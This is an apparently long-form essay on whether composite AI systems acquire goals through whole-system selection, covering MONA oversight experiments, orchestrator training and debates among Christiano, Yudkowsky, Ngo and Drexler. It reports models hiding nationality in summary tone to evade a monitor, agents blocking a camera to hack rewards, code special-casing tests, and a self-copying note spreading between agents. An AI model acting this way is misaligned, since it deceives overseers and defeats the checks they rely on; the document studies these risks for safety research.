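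The other experiment concerned loans. The researchers invented applications in which nationality predicted the correct decision every time: the right answer was to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Whether income exceeded expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. The model first wrote a summary, which lost up to one point if a monitor found references to nationality. It then decided from the summary alone, gaining a point for a correct decision and losing one for a wrong decision. Without using nationality, the best average score for decisions was

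$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4.$$

The MONA model scored about that. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored well above it, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise in either model's summaries. The second model had learned to convey nationality through tone. Its summary for a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 cited a very low debt-to-income ratio, while its summary for an otherwise identical English teacher stressed how little disposable income she had. When the researchers swapped the nationality on applications and changed nothing else, the second model's performance fell sharply but the MONA model's did not.

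One run made it less certain that the monitor caused the model to hide nationality. The researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, yet the model still encoded it in tone. They suggest that the original model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality openly, and that this tendency influenced what it learned in training. The result still supports the claim that outcome rewards taught the first step to help the second.

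These two-step tasks are a small example of whole-system selection. Training reinforced summaries that led to rewarded decisions, much as natural selection favours retinal responses that help an animal survive. Nobody intended the summaries to contain a hidden code, but training could reinforce it without anyone understanding it.

### A box in front of the camera

To study longer plans, Farquhar and colleagues used a toy world called Camera Dropbox, based on a problem that Stuart Armstrong described in 2015. An agent on a 4-by-4 grid can push two boxes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per move. An agent that delivers one box in 6 moves scores 0.94. One that takes 20 moves to block the camera with a box and then deliver both scores 1.80.

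The researchers calculated approval from how valuable each situation would be to a policy that behaves as intended. They varied how many steps ahead the agents were trained to optimize. A one-step agent with accurate approval delivered a single box, but agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. Random errors in the approval made the one-step agent less reliable, but even with large errors, an agent with some intermediate horizon performed well without hacking.

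An agent that started out always blocking the camera also unlearned the trick when trained with MONA, in about as many steps as an untrained agent needed to learn the intended behaviour. Because this agent already knew the trick, the result shows that MONA can work by changing the incentive, not only by making the agent less likely to discover the trick.

A further experiment, in the paper's appendix, is closer to a composite of separate agents, but it was inconclusive. Two models bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each knew its own limit for each item. Farquhar and colleagues expected that training on whole series would teach the models to take turns winning at very low prices, while training on single auctions would not. The models did try to coordinate, for example by opening with a bid of 0.0001 or 0.01 to signal whether their limit was high or low. But both kinds of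 training ended with each model bidding up to its limit, which the researchers blamed on difficulties in training two models over long episodes. The result at least shows that rewarding separate models for a longer task doesn't reliably lead them to a shared strategy.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

Myopic optimisation is not enough if the approval contains information about what happened next. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with the loans by giving each summary to a frozen copy of the model and using the reward for the copy's decision as the approval for the summary. Training still optimised only one step ahead, but the model again learned to express nationality through tone. The frozen copy used that tone in its decisions, although it had not been trained to do so.

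The paper ranks several ways to produce approvals, from safest to least safe. An overseer can imagine finishing the task herself and approve only actions that would help her do it. She can also approve actions that seem useful assuming the agent will continue, even if she could not complete the plan herself. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to often be the best choice and used it in their main language-model experiments. The least safe way is to run the whole task in the real world and calculate approval from the result, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

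One awkward case is an overseer who asks a prediction market how well a loan summary will score. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in the summary and correctly predict a high score. The overseer, who sees only the price, would then approve the summary without knowing why it was expected to do well. Before any outcome has occurred, the forecast would have led her to approve an unwanted strategy that she would have rejected if she had understood it.

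### An independent check

Heath's paper extends the Camera Dropbox experiment and quantifies the contrast between ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA. This comparison uses data that the original researchers released, so it confirms their reported result but does not rerun the full experiment. Heath did train new agents with approvals from an automated overseer made up of two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates.

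| Training | Hacked the reward | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row probably reflects too little training rather than a severe trade-off between safety and usefulness. The agent had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, and that most of the new results come from single runs. More training might produce a competent agent, or it might bring the hacking back. The pilot therefore can't establish whether MONA remains safe with an imperfect overseer. That question matters because the ideal approval in the second row came from a policy that already solved the task in the intended way.

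### The exact difference from a brain

Let $x_i$ be everything the judge knows when rewarding step $i$, including the step itself, and let $G$ be the eventual success or failure of the whole task. The training signal for the step under outcome-based training has the form $f(x_i, G)$. Under strict per-step oversight, it has the form

$$f(x_i).$$

The judge may be uncertain or inconsistent, so $f$ can include some randomness, but the part gets no signal from the whole's success. Per-step oversight is therefore strict only if later rewards don't enter the training of earlier steps and the judge doesn't use the outcome.

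The reward will still tend to go along with success, because a good judge approves of steps that usually help. But the reward depends on the judge's prediction of what will help, so changing the outcome after the judgement would not change it. If the judge mistakenly approved of plausible plans that ruin every repair, the plan-writing call in the software-repair pipeline could keep producing them, and the reward would go on reinforcing them.

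Strict oversight loosely resembles the Price equation without its term for selection between groups. The resemblance is loose because training adjusts a model's weights, and steps do not reproduce. The learning rule for synapses is a closer parallel, except that strict oversight uses a judgement of each step in place of the dopamine signal.

A mutation that helps a mouse notice hawks can spread even if nobody understands how it works. Training on outcomes can likewise reinforce a certain tone in a loan summary because it leads to the right decision, even if nobody predicted that it would. Under strict per-step oversight, a step gets no credit for a benefit that the judge did not anticipate. Brains are therefore a poor guide to how likely such a system is to acquire a goal that nobody foresaw, because the system lacks the process that fitted neurons to the goals of whole animals. It may still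 have goals, however.

### Where goals can still come from

The most obvious source of the agent's goal is the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the expected future reward under the best possible policy, an agent trained by MONA will follow a best possible policy for the whole task. Although it was trained to optimize only one step at a time, it would be an agent by the predictive definition, with the task's goal as its own. In Camera Dropbox, the approvals came from a policy that put one box in the hole, and the agent appeared to pursue that goal.

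In the theorem, "best" means best according to the measured reward, which may be wrong. Myopic optimisation is therefore only as safe as the plans the overseer endorses. In Camera Dropbox, an overseer who accurately predicted which plan would earn the highest measured reward, without asking what the designers wanted, would approve of blocking the camera.

Richard Ngo raised a related objection in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020), which Filan put to Lindner. Suppose an AI system is writing a book, and a reader approves or disapproves of its opening paragraph by imagining how the book will continue. The system could learn to write an opening that makes the reader imagine a bestseller, even though the book would be propaganda for AI. The long-term planning then takes place in the reader's imagination, and if the reader imagines wrongly, their approval can reward the first step of a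 harmful strategy. MONA makes this less likely only if people are better at recognising bad plans in advance than at recognising their effects afterwards, or if a system trained on outcomes would exploit the same weakness more thoroughly.

MONA also does not address tricks that take only one step. In the programming experiment, some models wrote code that checked for each expected test and returned the answer from a list. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long programs. A chatbot that flatters users also needs only one reply to earn a good rating. Lindner thinks such tricks are easier to detect, since a model has fewer ways to mislead its judge in one step than in ten, and can't first lead the judge into an unfamiliar situation. This is plausible if the steps are small. A model can do much more in a step that lets it run a company for a week than in one that lets it send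 a single email, and Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep each step safely smaller than anything that could do unacceptable harm.

The lack of a training incentive for a goal doesn't prove that a model lacks that goal. In their post, Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model might reason about its own aims and take an action that commits its later selves to them. Training would not reward this action for its long-term effects, but a model that earns high approval for other reasons might happen to behave this way. MONA can also accidentally reinforce the first step of a harmful plan if that step looks good.

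AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the strongest version of this case in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023). He grants that the method solves the narrow problem of accidentally rewarding a system for small, unnoticed attempts to gain power, but he worries about systems that think for a long time before each step. Understanding the consequences of its proposals helps such a system predict what an auditor will approve, because the auditor cares about those consequences too. Proposals with good consequences then usually get good audits, so training may reinforce a desire for certain consequences along with a desire for approval. The two desires could first conflict in a situation where the system can act on its desire for those consequences before anyone corrects it.

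Byrnes's argument depends on how much thinking happens inside a step. He would not worry about hidden plans if each step allowed only a little computation, though he doubts that such a system could do much useful work. He also assumes a future AI that learns somewhat as people do within their lifetimes, and he allows that systems built on language models may differ. He describes how a long-term goal could arise without any reward for distant results, but does not estimate how often that would happen.

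### What strict oversight costs

Byrnes is more confident of another objection, that the method would make advanced AI far less capable. He asks the reader to imagine an employee who believes, before sending each email, that the world is about to end and that the boss will then judge the email without sending it. Such an employee would have no reason to care whether anyone replies. Real employees, even lazy ones, know they will live with some of the consequences.

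He expects particular trouble when the worker knows things the judge doesn't. An AI system designing an aircraft might propose asking the bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper steel. That could be an excellent question, but the judge would need to know the project almost as well as the system does to tell it apart from thousands of equally plausible ones. Information gathering is even harder to judge. A system might ask for $225 to buy a laser safety standard because it is unsure of a rule, and the judge can't check whether it is really unsure. Training would then favour requests that look informative to the judge, whether or not they fill a gap in what the system knows.

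In the comments under the companion post, Shah, one of the MONA researchers, was more optimistic about ordinary computer tasks. If an overseer carelessly approves a click on a restaurant's menu when the agent should be booking a table, the agent's next step is to go back, and the overseer is unlikely to make the same mistake twice in a row. He expected such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but not useless. He also recommended letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action, which would prevent many silly errors but relax the strict rule slightly, because the next state would then affect the reward.

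Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA has a drawback. Their example, which Byrnes also uses, is Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players first thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging it in advance would probably have rejected it, so MONA would have had difficulty teaching it. Ruling out such moves in Go would have had no benefit, because the measured reward, winning, is exactly what the designers wanted. But when the measured reward is only a rough guide to what people want, a high-scoring strategy that the overseer doesn't understand might be a discovery or a way of gaming the measure, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

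The MONA paper argues that per-step oversight need not reduce performance as much as Byrnes fears. If the approvals are based on the results an expert would expect to get, perfect MONA training produces an agent that earns at least as much reward as the expert, because the agent picks the best action at each step and the expert may not. This guarantee assumes that the approvals are accurate, so it does not answer Byrnes's point about judges who lack the context to be accurate.

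Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought that developers could still notice and correct most reward hacking, and that better monitoring should come first. They were more worried about developers training a capable system on both outcomes and a monitor's warnings, which they compared to treating bacteria with a weak antibiotic. Such training removes only the bad behaviour that the monitor can detect.

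## How whole-system results can still shape a designed composite

Strict per-step oversight controls only how training adjusts the weights behind a step. The results of whole tasks can still shape the parts through a company's choice of which finished pipeline to ship, the way someone developed the prompts, or what a model learned before the company licensed it. A composite may then resemble a brain more closely than its training rules suggest.

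### Keeping the best of several pipelines

Developers often build several complete pipelines, run them on the same tasks and keep the one that scores highest. They use the ranking only to choose among whole designs, much as Muir kept or rejected whole families of hens.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from Moonshot AI, compares three arrangements of one language model on BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research questions that take many steps to answer. It reports scores of 60.6% for the model on its own, 74.9% when the surrounding software discarded accumulated text to make room, and 78.4% with a team of sub-agents. A company that used such figures to decide what to release would be selecting on whole-system results, even if it did no further training.

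Choosing a design by whole-system results can favour a feature that nobody noticed. Suppose a team compares twelve repair pipelines by the share of tests that pass, and one pipeline's planning prompt happens to make the next model call more likely to weaken any test it can't satisfy. That pipeline may well score highest, even if training rewarded every call only for its own step. But the team can only choose among features that the twelve designs already have.

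### Automated search for prompts and workflows

A program can also generate the candidates. In Meta Agent Search, from *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), a language model reads an archive of earlier designs, describes a new one and writes it as code. The model reviews the design twice for novelty, and the program then scores it on validation tasks. If the code fails, the model has up to five attempts to fix it. The final scores therefore influence which calls the designed system makes, in what order and with what instructions. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) calls this cycle "sample-evaluate-iterate" and finds it in other systems, including AutoFlow and Weak-for-Strong.

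GEPA (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) changes only a system's prompts and leaves the model weights fixed. In each round, it picks one version of the system and one language-model module within it, then runs that version on a few tasks. A language model rewrites the module's prompt based on the current prompt, a record of the run, the final score and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message. GEPA keeps the new version if the whole system's average score on those tasks improves.

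Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six benchmarks, including competition mathematics and questions that require several searches. With Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA raised the average score from 45.2 to 54.9. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights, reached 48.9, though it did better than GEPA on one of the mathematics tests. GRPO used 24,000 runs per benchmark, while GEPA used about 3,900 on average. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average from 53.0 to 65.2.

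One of the rewritten prompts shows how results for the whole system can reshape a part. It was for a module that wrote the second search query in a question-answering system. The original instruction was only to write a query from the question and a summary of the first search's results. The new instruction was to look for whatever the first search had missed. For example, if the summary gave the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the module should search for the region. The module's instructions now depended on what the rest of the system lacked, as a retinal cell's response depends on what helps the whole animal.

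Unlike a change in a synapse, a new prompt is in English, so an engineer can read it, but reading it doesn't always reveal what it will do. In another experiment, Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score, so GEPA searched for prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail at mathematics. They asked for distracting trivia but did not choose which trivia. The search produced a prompt that mentioned honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and the share of correct answers fell from 76% to 10%. The model usually ended its response with the placeholder for the answer instead of a number, which few people would have predicted from the prompt.

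In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), coding agents rewrite their own code. The system picks parents from an archive, lets them produce modified versions, adds some of those to the archive and discards the rest. The agents cannot edit the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, which the researchers fixed. By contrast, *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that Hyperagents and Gödel Agent make the procedure for modifying agents editable too. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, a measure closer to biological fitness.

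### Training the orchestrator

The team of sub-agents in Moonshot's comparison has a leader, called an orchestrator, which decides when to create sub-agents and what to ask of them. Moonshot trains it by reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{perf}}$ measures how well the system did on the whole task. $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards creating sub-agents, because an orchestrator may otherwise learn to do everything itself. An orchestrator could exploit that reward by creating many sub-agents without dividing the work sensibly, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards completed sub-tasks. Training gradually reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero, so by the end the reward depends only on the result of the whole task.

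The sub-agents stay frozen during this training. They come from intermediate versions of the model, and the training treats their answers as outside information. Moonshot says it froze them because training everything together is unstable and the final result is a poor guide to which agents performed well. The final answer can be correct even if a sub-agent made a mistake, or wrong even if some sub-agents did their work correctly.

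Whole-system results therefore shape how work is divided among the components, but they don't change the components themselves. The launch page for Kimi K2.5 advertises up to 100 sub-agents without predefined roles or hand-crafted workflows, so people designed the training process but not the specific way each task is split up.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
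| WideSearch, for broad information gathering | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own swarm benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 |

These gains reflect the whole arrangement. To measure what training the orchestrator added, Moonshot would have had to compare the swarm with an identical one whose orchestrator had no such training. On BrowseComp, discarding old text had already raised the single agent's score to 74.9, so much of the gain may come from keeping each model's working text short. Moonshot also designed its own benchmark to favour parallel work. But the report shows accuracy and the use of parallel sub-agents rising together during training, which suggests that the orchestrator learned something about dividing tasks.

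Moonshot has since enlarged the swarm. Its page on the current Kimi's *Agent Swarm* product lists limits of 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps and describes the same training method. Other developers also train only the orchestrator. *E$^3$-Orch* (2026) freezes the models that carry out the work and rewards the orchestrator for task performance, low cost and complete plans.

*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) adds feedback from sub-agents to the final reward and calls this feedback process supervision. But feedback on a delegated sub-task arrives only when the sub-agent finishes, often after dozens of steps. The orchestrator therefore learns from the results of its decision, which strict per-step oversight forbids.

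Developers can also reverse the arrangement, training a helper while the main model stays frozen. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes s3, a search agent whose reward is

$$\text{accuracy with its documents} - \text{accuracy with ordinary search results},$$

where both terms refer to the frozen model's final answers. If the model answers a question correctly only with the searcher's documents, the reward is 1. If it answers correctly only with the ordinary results, the reward is −1.

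The searcher can earn this reward through any property of the documents that helps the frozen model, whether or not a person would recognise it as useful. The loan experiment, in which approval for summaries depended on a frozen model's decisions, had already shown that a model can learn a hidden code under this arrangement. The searcher also resembles a neuron more closely than Moonshot's sub-agents do, because the whole system's success changes how the searcher does its narrow job.

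### Parts that were trained before they were assembled

Even a developer who avoids all these methods usually starts with a language model trained on human writing, which is full of plans. The supplier has often trained the model on outcomes as well. The Kimi K2.5 report describes reinforcement learning in which a fixed rule rewards correct final results on reasoning and tool-use tasks. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, the later Kimi K3 was trained on such tasks in 51 million isolated virtual machines. Freezing a model after such training prevents further changes but doesn't undo what it has learned.

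For some products, training continues after release. Schmid (2026) reports in *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* that Cursor trains its coding model, Composer 2, with reinforcement learning on user traffic. Results in actual use can therefore change the model's weights.

HCH's parts also have a history before they join it, because they are people. When the commenter who challenged Christiano pointed out that employers cannot fully rely on employees, Christiano attributed much of the problem to the employees' evolutionary history and their own thinking, both of which a person would also bring to a tree of Hughs.

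A pipeline's parts may therefore be agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* offers some evidence about the models themselves. Its grid-world agent did worse as the task became harder, but changes to the grid that left the difficulty the same had little effect. An observer who assumed that the agent was trying to reach its goal could therefore make useful predictions about what it would do in unfamiliar layouts. When the agent reasoned before moving, its internal activity also shifted from information about the map towards the choice of its next action.

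In other respects, language models behave quite unlike human agents. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let five models choose which goals to work on. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, either kept exploiting one solution or performed surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike. The experiment tests how models choose goals, so it isn't evidence against their ability to pursue a goal somebody gives them. That ability is enough for agency in the predictive sense.

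Whether a model acts as an agent also depends on how a pipeline uses it. When a call only translates one sentence, attributing a goal to the model adds little to predicting its output. The same model may be better described as an agent when it controls a browser for an hour. So knowing that the parts are language models isn't enough to tell whether the parts are agents or whether the whole system is one.

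If the parts are agents, the argument from neurons no longer fits the system exactly, but a safety argument that relies on the parts having no goals doesn't either. To show that the system is safe, one must rule out that a part's own goal spreads to the whole. This is harder because the copies are similar, so many calls may share the same unwanted tendency.

### Selection while the system is running

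A composite can also undergo selection without anyone training it or choosing between versions. In his reply to the same commenter, Christiano named three possible sources of harmful pressure inside a system of people: deliberate optimisation by people who need to compete, the spread of ideas between people, and occasional harmful goal-seeking by an individual.

In deliberate optimisation, the workers themselves test alternatives and keep whatever scores best. This already happens in AI systems. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA, which searches over prompts, directly on the tasks they wanted solved, including writing programs for an AMD chip. The programs GPT-4o wrote without GEPA, with up to ten attempts at improving each one, used 4.25% of the chip's vector-processing capacity on average. With GEPA, the programs used 30.52%. Agrawal and colleagues regard these results as preliminary. Christiano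 worries that people may feel forced to run such searches to compete, yet be unable to align what the searches produce.

The spread of ideas works differently, because an idea can multiply without improving the final result. Suppose each call passes work to three others and copies a note into each request with probability $p$. On average, each copy of the note produces $3p$ new ones. If $p = 0.4$, this is 1.2, and after 20 levels of delegation there are on average about 38 copies at the bottom level. If $p = 0.3$, it is 0.9, and the note will probably have died out. A note with the instruction "copy this to everyone you consult" could spread even if it makes every answer worse.

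This resembles the within-group term in Price's equation more than whole-system selection. It becomes the latter if the software saves notes from successful runs and gives them to later ones. The final results of earlier runs then shape what later calls read, even though every weight stays fixed and a judge has approved each step.

Occasional goal-seeking needs no selection to begin with, only a large number of workers. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of pursuing a harmful goal, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is

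$$1 - 0.9999^{n}.$$

The chance of having at least one such worker is about 10% with 1,000 workers and nearly 100% with 100,000. One such worker may not matter if the others ignore its answer. It becomes dangerous if it can recruit others, perhaps by writing a note that they pass on.

Christiano thought there were plausible ways to deal with all three pressures. The commenter replied that Christiano's approach assumes engineers can keep the system's environment free of adversaries. Neither gave evidence of how often any of them would arise.

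### How many bits get through

These routes differ greatly in how much they can convey about whole-system results. Suppose a developer compares 1,024 finished pipelines and keeps the best. Once the candidates exist, the results $R$ affect the final design only through $K$, the number of the winning pipeline. The information that $K$ carries about $R$ therefore satisfies

$$I(R;K) \le H(K) \le \log_2 1024 = 10 \text{ bits}.$$

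Here $H(K)$ is the uncertainty about which pipeline will win. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, and ten such answers can identify one of 1,024 candidates.

Suppose a developer trains a system on 100,000 tasks with a pass-or-fail reward for each. If everything else about the training stays the same, the final weights depend only on the sequence of 100,000 rewards, which can carry at most 100,000 bits.

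| Process | Calculation | Most bits about results |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the best of 3 arrangements | $\log_2 3$ | 1.6 |
| Keep the best of 1,024 pipelines | $\log_2 1024$ | 10 |
| Repeat that choice for 100 rounds of new variants | $100 \times 10$ | 1,000 |
| Train on 100,000 pass-or-fail episodes | $100{,}000 \times 1$ | 100,000 |

The actual amount of information is often much smaller. If a system passes only 1% of its tasks, nearly every episode ends in the expected failure. Each reward then carries at most 0.081 bits on average, so 100,000 episodes provide at most about 8,100 bits. Training may also leave much of that information unused.

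Real training rewards can be more detailed than pass or fail. *COLLATOR* (2026) describes an orchestrator trained for 1,500 steps, with 16 candidate plans scored in each reward call. If each step makes one call, that gives 24,000 scores, which carry at most 24,000 bits if they are pass or fail and possibly more if they are more finely graded. Written feedback can convey even more, because a compiler's message may identify the faulty line as well as report the failure. That extra information is probably one reason GEPA could outperform GRPO with far fewer runs, although the language model that rewrites the prompts also contributes a lot of prior knowledge.

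The bound limits how closely results can fit a design to consequences that nobody foresaw. A search through 1,024 random designs has a reasonable chance of finding a feature that one design in a thousand has, but almost no chance of finding one that only one in a billion has. If a pipeline chosen this way pursues an elaborate goal, most of the explanation must lie in the process that produced the candidates or in the models they contain. If the pipeline was instead trained over 100,000 episodes, the rewards could explain much more.

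The number of bits is an upper limit on one kind of influence, but it does not measure agency. One bit is enough to choose between the chess program that plays to win and the version with $-e(s)$ that plays to lose, and both were agents before anyone chose. A spam filter, by contrast, can learn from 100,000 labelled emails without acquiring a goal. Whether the influence produces an agent depends on what the results rewarded and what the parts could already do.

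### Reading the development record

Whole-system selection is therefore a matter of degree, and a developer can usually find out how much of it a composite has undergone. The record for the repair pipeline would include how many complete designs the team compared, which prompts, code or weights the team changed in response to final results, and how many scored runs it used. It would also include the model supplier's earlier training and any notes the pipeline carries from one job to the next.

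If the team picked one of three designs and built it from models trained only to predict text, selecting for whole-system results could have done little to shape the system. A swarm whose orchestrator and sub-agents have all learned from the outcomes of long tasks is much closer to a brain in this respect, even if a judge also scores every step.

Outsiders can rarely check whether a company trained its system's agents to coordinate. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) examined public material on three commercial systems and found that only Moonshot disclosed training its orchestrator with reinforcement learning. In their public documents, OpenAI and Anthropic describe how Codex and Claude Code run agents in parallel or delegate work to sub-agents, but do not say whether they trained that coordination. Even Moonshot has not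 published enough for others to reproduce its training.

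## Whether capability alone makes a composite goal-directed

Critics can answer that whether a system is goal-directed should be judged by what it can do, not by how it was developed. On this view, some problems are so hard that a system can solve them only by considering possible actions, predicting their consequences, and choosing the actions with the right ones. A composite that solves such problems must then be choosing actions for their effects, whatever process selected its parts. Evolution would be just one way to produce such a system, and a brain would be a fair comparison for any composite as capable as a brain.

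### Search by consequences

In September 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky debated much the same question in a written conversation hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Ngo expected that AI systems could come to understand the world much better than people do while being much less agentic. He suggested that a system trained only to prove theorems might far surpass human mathematicians without having any goal outside mathematics. He also pointed to GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that could do some reasoning but could not keep it coherent over longer stretches. That example is now dated, because developers train models on long sequences of tool use.

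Yudkowsky, who asked readers not to present any one of his points as his main argument, replied that Ngo was underestimating what hard tasks have in common. He described them as searches for an input that leads to a high-scoring result. In symbols, the task is to find

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathrm{score}(\mathrm{result}(x)),$$

where $x$ is a plan, $\mathrm{result}(x)$ is what would happen if someone carried it out, and the score measures how good that would be. The formula leaves open what does the searching. Yudkowsky imagined a time machine with no mind at all that simply emits whatever output will in fact lead to the most paperclips. He thought it would be at least as dangerous as a very intelligent mind with that aim. When Ngo asked why a planning system couldn't be indifferent to consequences, Yudkowsky answered that the consequentialism lies not in the system but in "the work you're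 trying to do".

Yudkowsky argued that writing rules is not a practical way to avoid search, because the world is complicated and even a simple goal requires complicated behaviour. A rule book that worked as well as a hunter-gatherer would need an unmanageable number of rules of the form "if you observe this, do that". Someone who can model the world and search for good actions needs far fewer instructions.

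He also expected that the ability to search would carry over from one task to others. A system that drives red cars very well is almost certainly close to being able to drive blue ones, even if it has never seen one. Hard problems contain many smaller problems, and he thought training would usually produce patterns that work across all of them before it produced a separate trick for each.

In a discussion about a cat catching a mouse, Yudkowsky warned that someone could inspect every neuron for goal-directedness, fail to find it, and wrongly conclude that the cat isn't goal-directed. But his account of cats depends on selection. When a cat misses a mouse, the failure adjusts little pieces of its brain, and those pieces later steer it towards mice even if none of them is searching at the time. This selection acts on the whole system within the cat's lifetime, on top of the evolution that built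 the cat. So the cat is not an example of capability producing a goal without selection. People are a better example because they also compare plans explicitly, which Yudkowsky thought was part of the reason humans have spaceships and cats don't.

Yudkowsky's claim was also less absolute than the time machine may suggest. He said that "very very little is universally necessary" across all possible designs, and that he was talking about what developers are likely to build first. He accepted that a system might prove theorems at a superhuman level without being agentic, if an outer program directed the search and the learned part only recognised patterns. He also asked whether an AI could be superhuman at designing tiny machines but not at manipulating people, and answered "perhaps, but not by default". He supported this claim about probability with a general theory of intelligence that, by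 his own account, he had repeatedly failed to convey to others.

### Workers who live for a day

Yudkowsky had applied a similar idea directly to composites three years earlier, in the objections to Christiano that MIRI published in 2018. He imagined copies of a bright worker who each run for at most one day in total, start out knowing only arithmetic, and can just about master algebra by evening. He asked how a system of such workers could invent Hessian-free optimisation without simply operating a computer that runs an advanced AI they do not understand.

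Hessian-free optimisation is a way of training neural networks that uses information about how the slopes of the error change. For a network with a million weights, the full table of these changes, called the Hessian, has a trillion entries. The method never writes the table down. It needs only the table's effect on a chosen direction $v$, which it can approximate from two ordinary slope calculations:

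$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla f(\theta + \varepsilon v) - \nabla f(\theta)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $f$ is the network's error, $\theta$ is its list of weights, $\nabla f$ is the list of slopes, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. Once somebody has this formula, it is easy to divide the arithmetic among people who understand none of it. The hard part is seeing that the full table is unnecessary. Yudkowsky chose the example because he could think of no everyday metaphor that would explain it well enough for someone without calculus to use it in a design.

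The challenge leaves Christiano with two unattractive options. Either some worker understands the method, which takes more than a day, or none does and the workers blindly carry out whatever process invents it, like the well-meaning people who operate his Turing machine. Yudkowsky was not sure that people of slightly below average intelligence who lived for one day would ever invent the wheel.

Christiano responded by proposing experiments, which he hoped could settle his disagreement with Yudkowsky over decomposition. The literal example, inventing new algorithms, was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, but he thought composites could do things that looked to him even harder. He first wanted to know which tasks Yudkowsky would count as harder.

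Christiano accepted that decomposing problems through amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected even people with little time each to converge on good enough answers eventually. Yudkowsky doubted this and gave the example of a Go-playing network that improves for a while when it runs longer and then stops improving. He argued that training a second network to imitate its later states would not help, because nothing outside the system would show whether its moves were getting better.

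A middle possibility is that the workers leave notes good enough for later workers to build on. Science accumulates knowledge this way, although scientists spend years learning their own part of it. Whether a day is enough depends on how much a worker must understand at once, which is what Christiano wanted to test.

### Drexler's services and Ngo's answer

Drexler answers the argument from capability by saying that a collection of AI services could perform any task a person can without being a single agent. Ngo, who had discussed the idea with him several times, summarised it in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). The services are limited to their own tasks and, unlike the parts of a single rational agent, can compete with one another and criticise one another's work. If they do the job as well as a unified agent would, few customers will want the agent.

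Drexler accepts that concerns about agents are important. A forum post, *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, quotes him as saying that their importance is "assumed, not debated".

Ngo partly agreed. He thought services might well replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs long before anyone built a single system that could do everything. But he objected that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Yudkowsky's one-day workers are an extreme case of the second problem.

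Ngo's example was the essay he was writing, which required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. That impression came from conversations and reading, and it changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could hold it while another wrote the essay. He allowed that advanced AI might have modules, but doubted that modules whose roles people had specified, or could even understand, would do as well as modules that a system had learned without such restrictions. Trained systems were already beating hand-designed ones on much simpler tasks.

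Ngo pointed out that if a "service" only has to do some useful computation, each lobe of the brain counts as one, and the combination is as dangerous as any other agent. Drexler's proposal therefore needs each service to have a known task. If developers get better results by dropping that requirement and training everything together, they will have added whole-system selection. The system would then resemble a brain because of how they trained it, and they would have trained it that way to make it more capable.

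Ngo's two other arguments apply even if the services stay separate. Somebody or something has to combine them for new tasks, and a service that does this well would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to carry out plans over long periods. If that service had a goal, it could use all the other services to pursue that goal. Drexler could answer, as Ngo anticipated, that bounded services might do the combining too, but that answer again depends on how well such work can be divided.

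The other argument is that a company has little reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on one AI's advice or another AI's execution. It may combine the two AIs and give the resulting system an open-ended instruction such as "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

### The commercial case for agents

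Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* develops that last argument. It discusses "tool" AIs, which only provide information for people to act on. Holden Karnofsky had argued that such tools could be safe and extremely useful, and used Google Maps as his example. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result.

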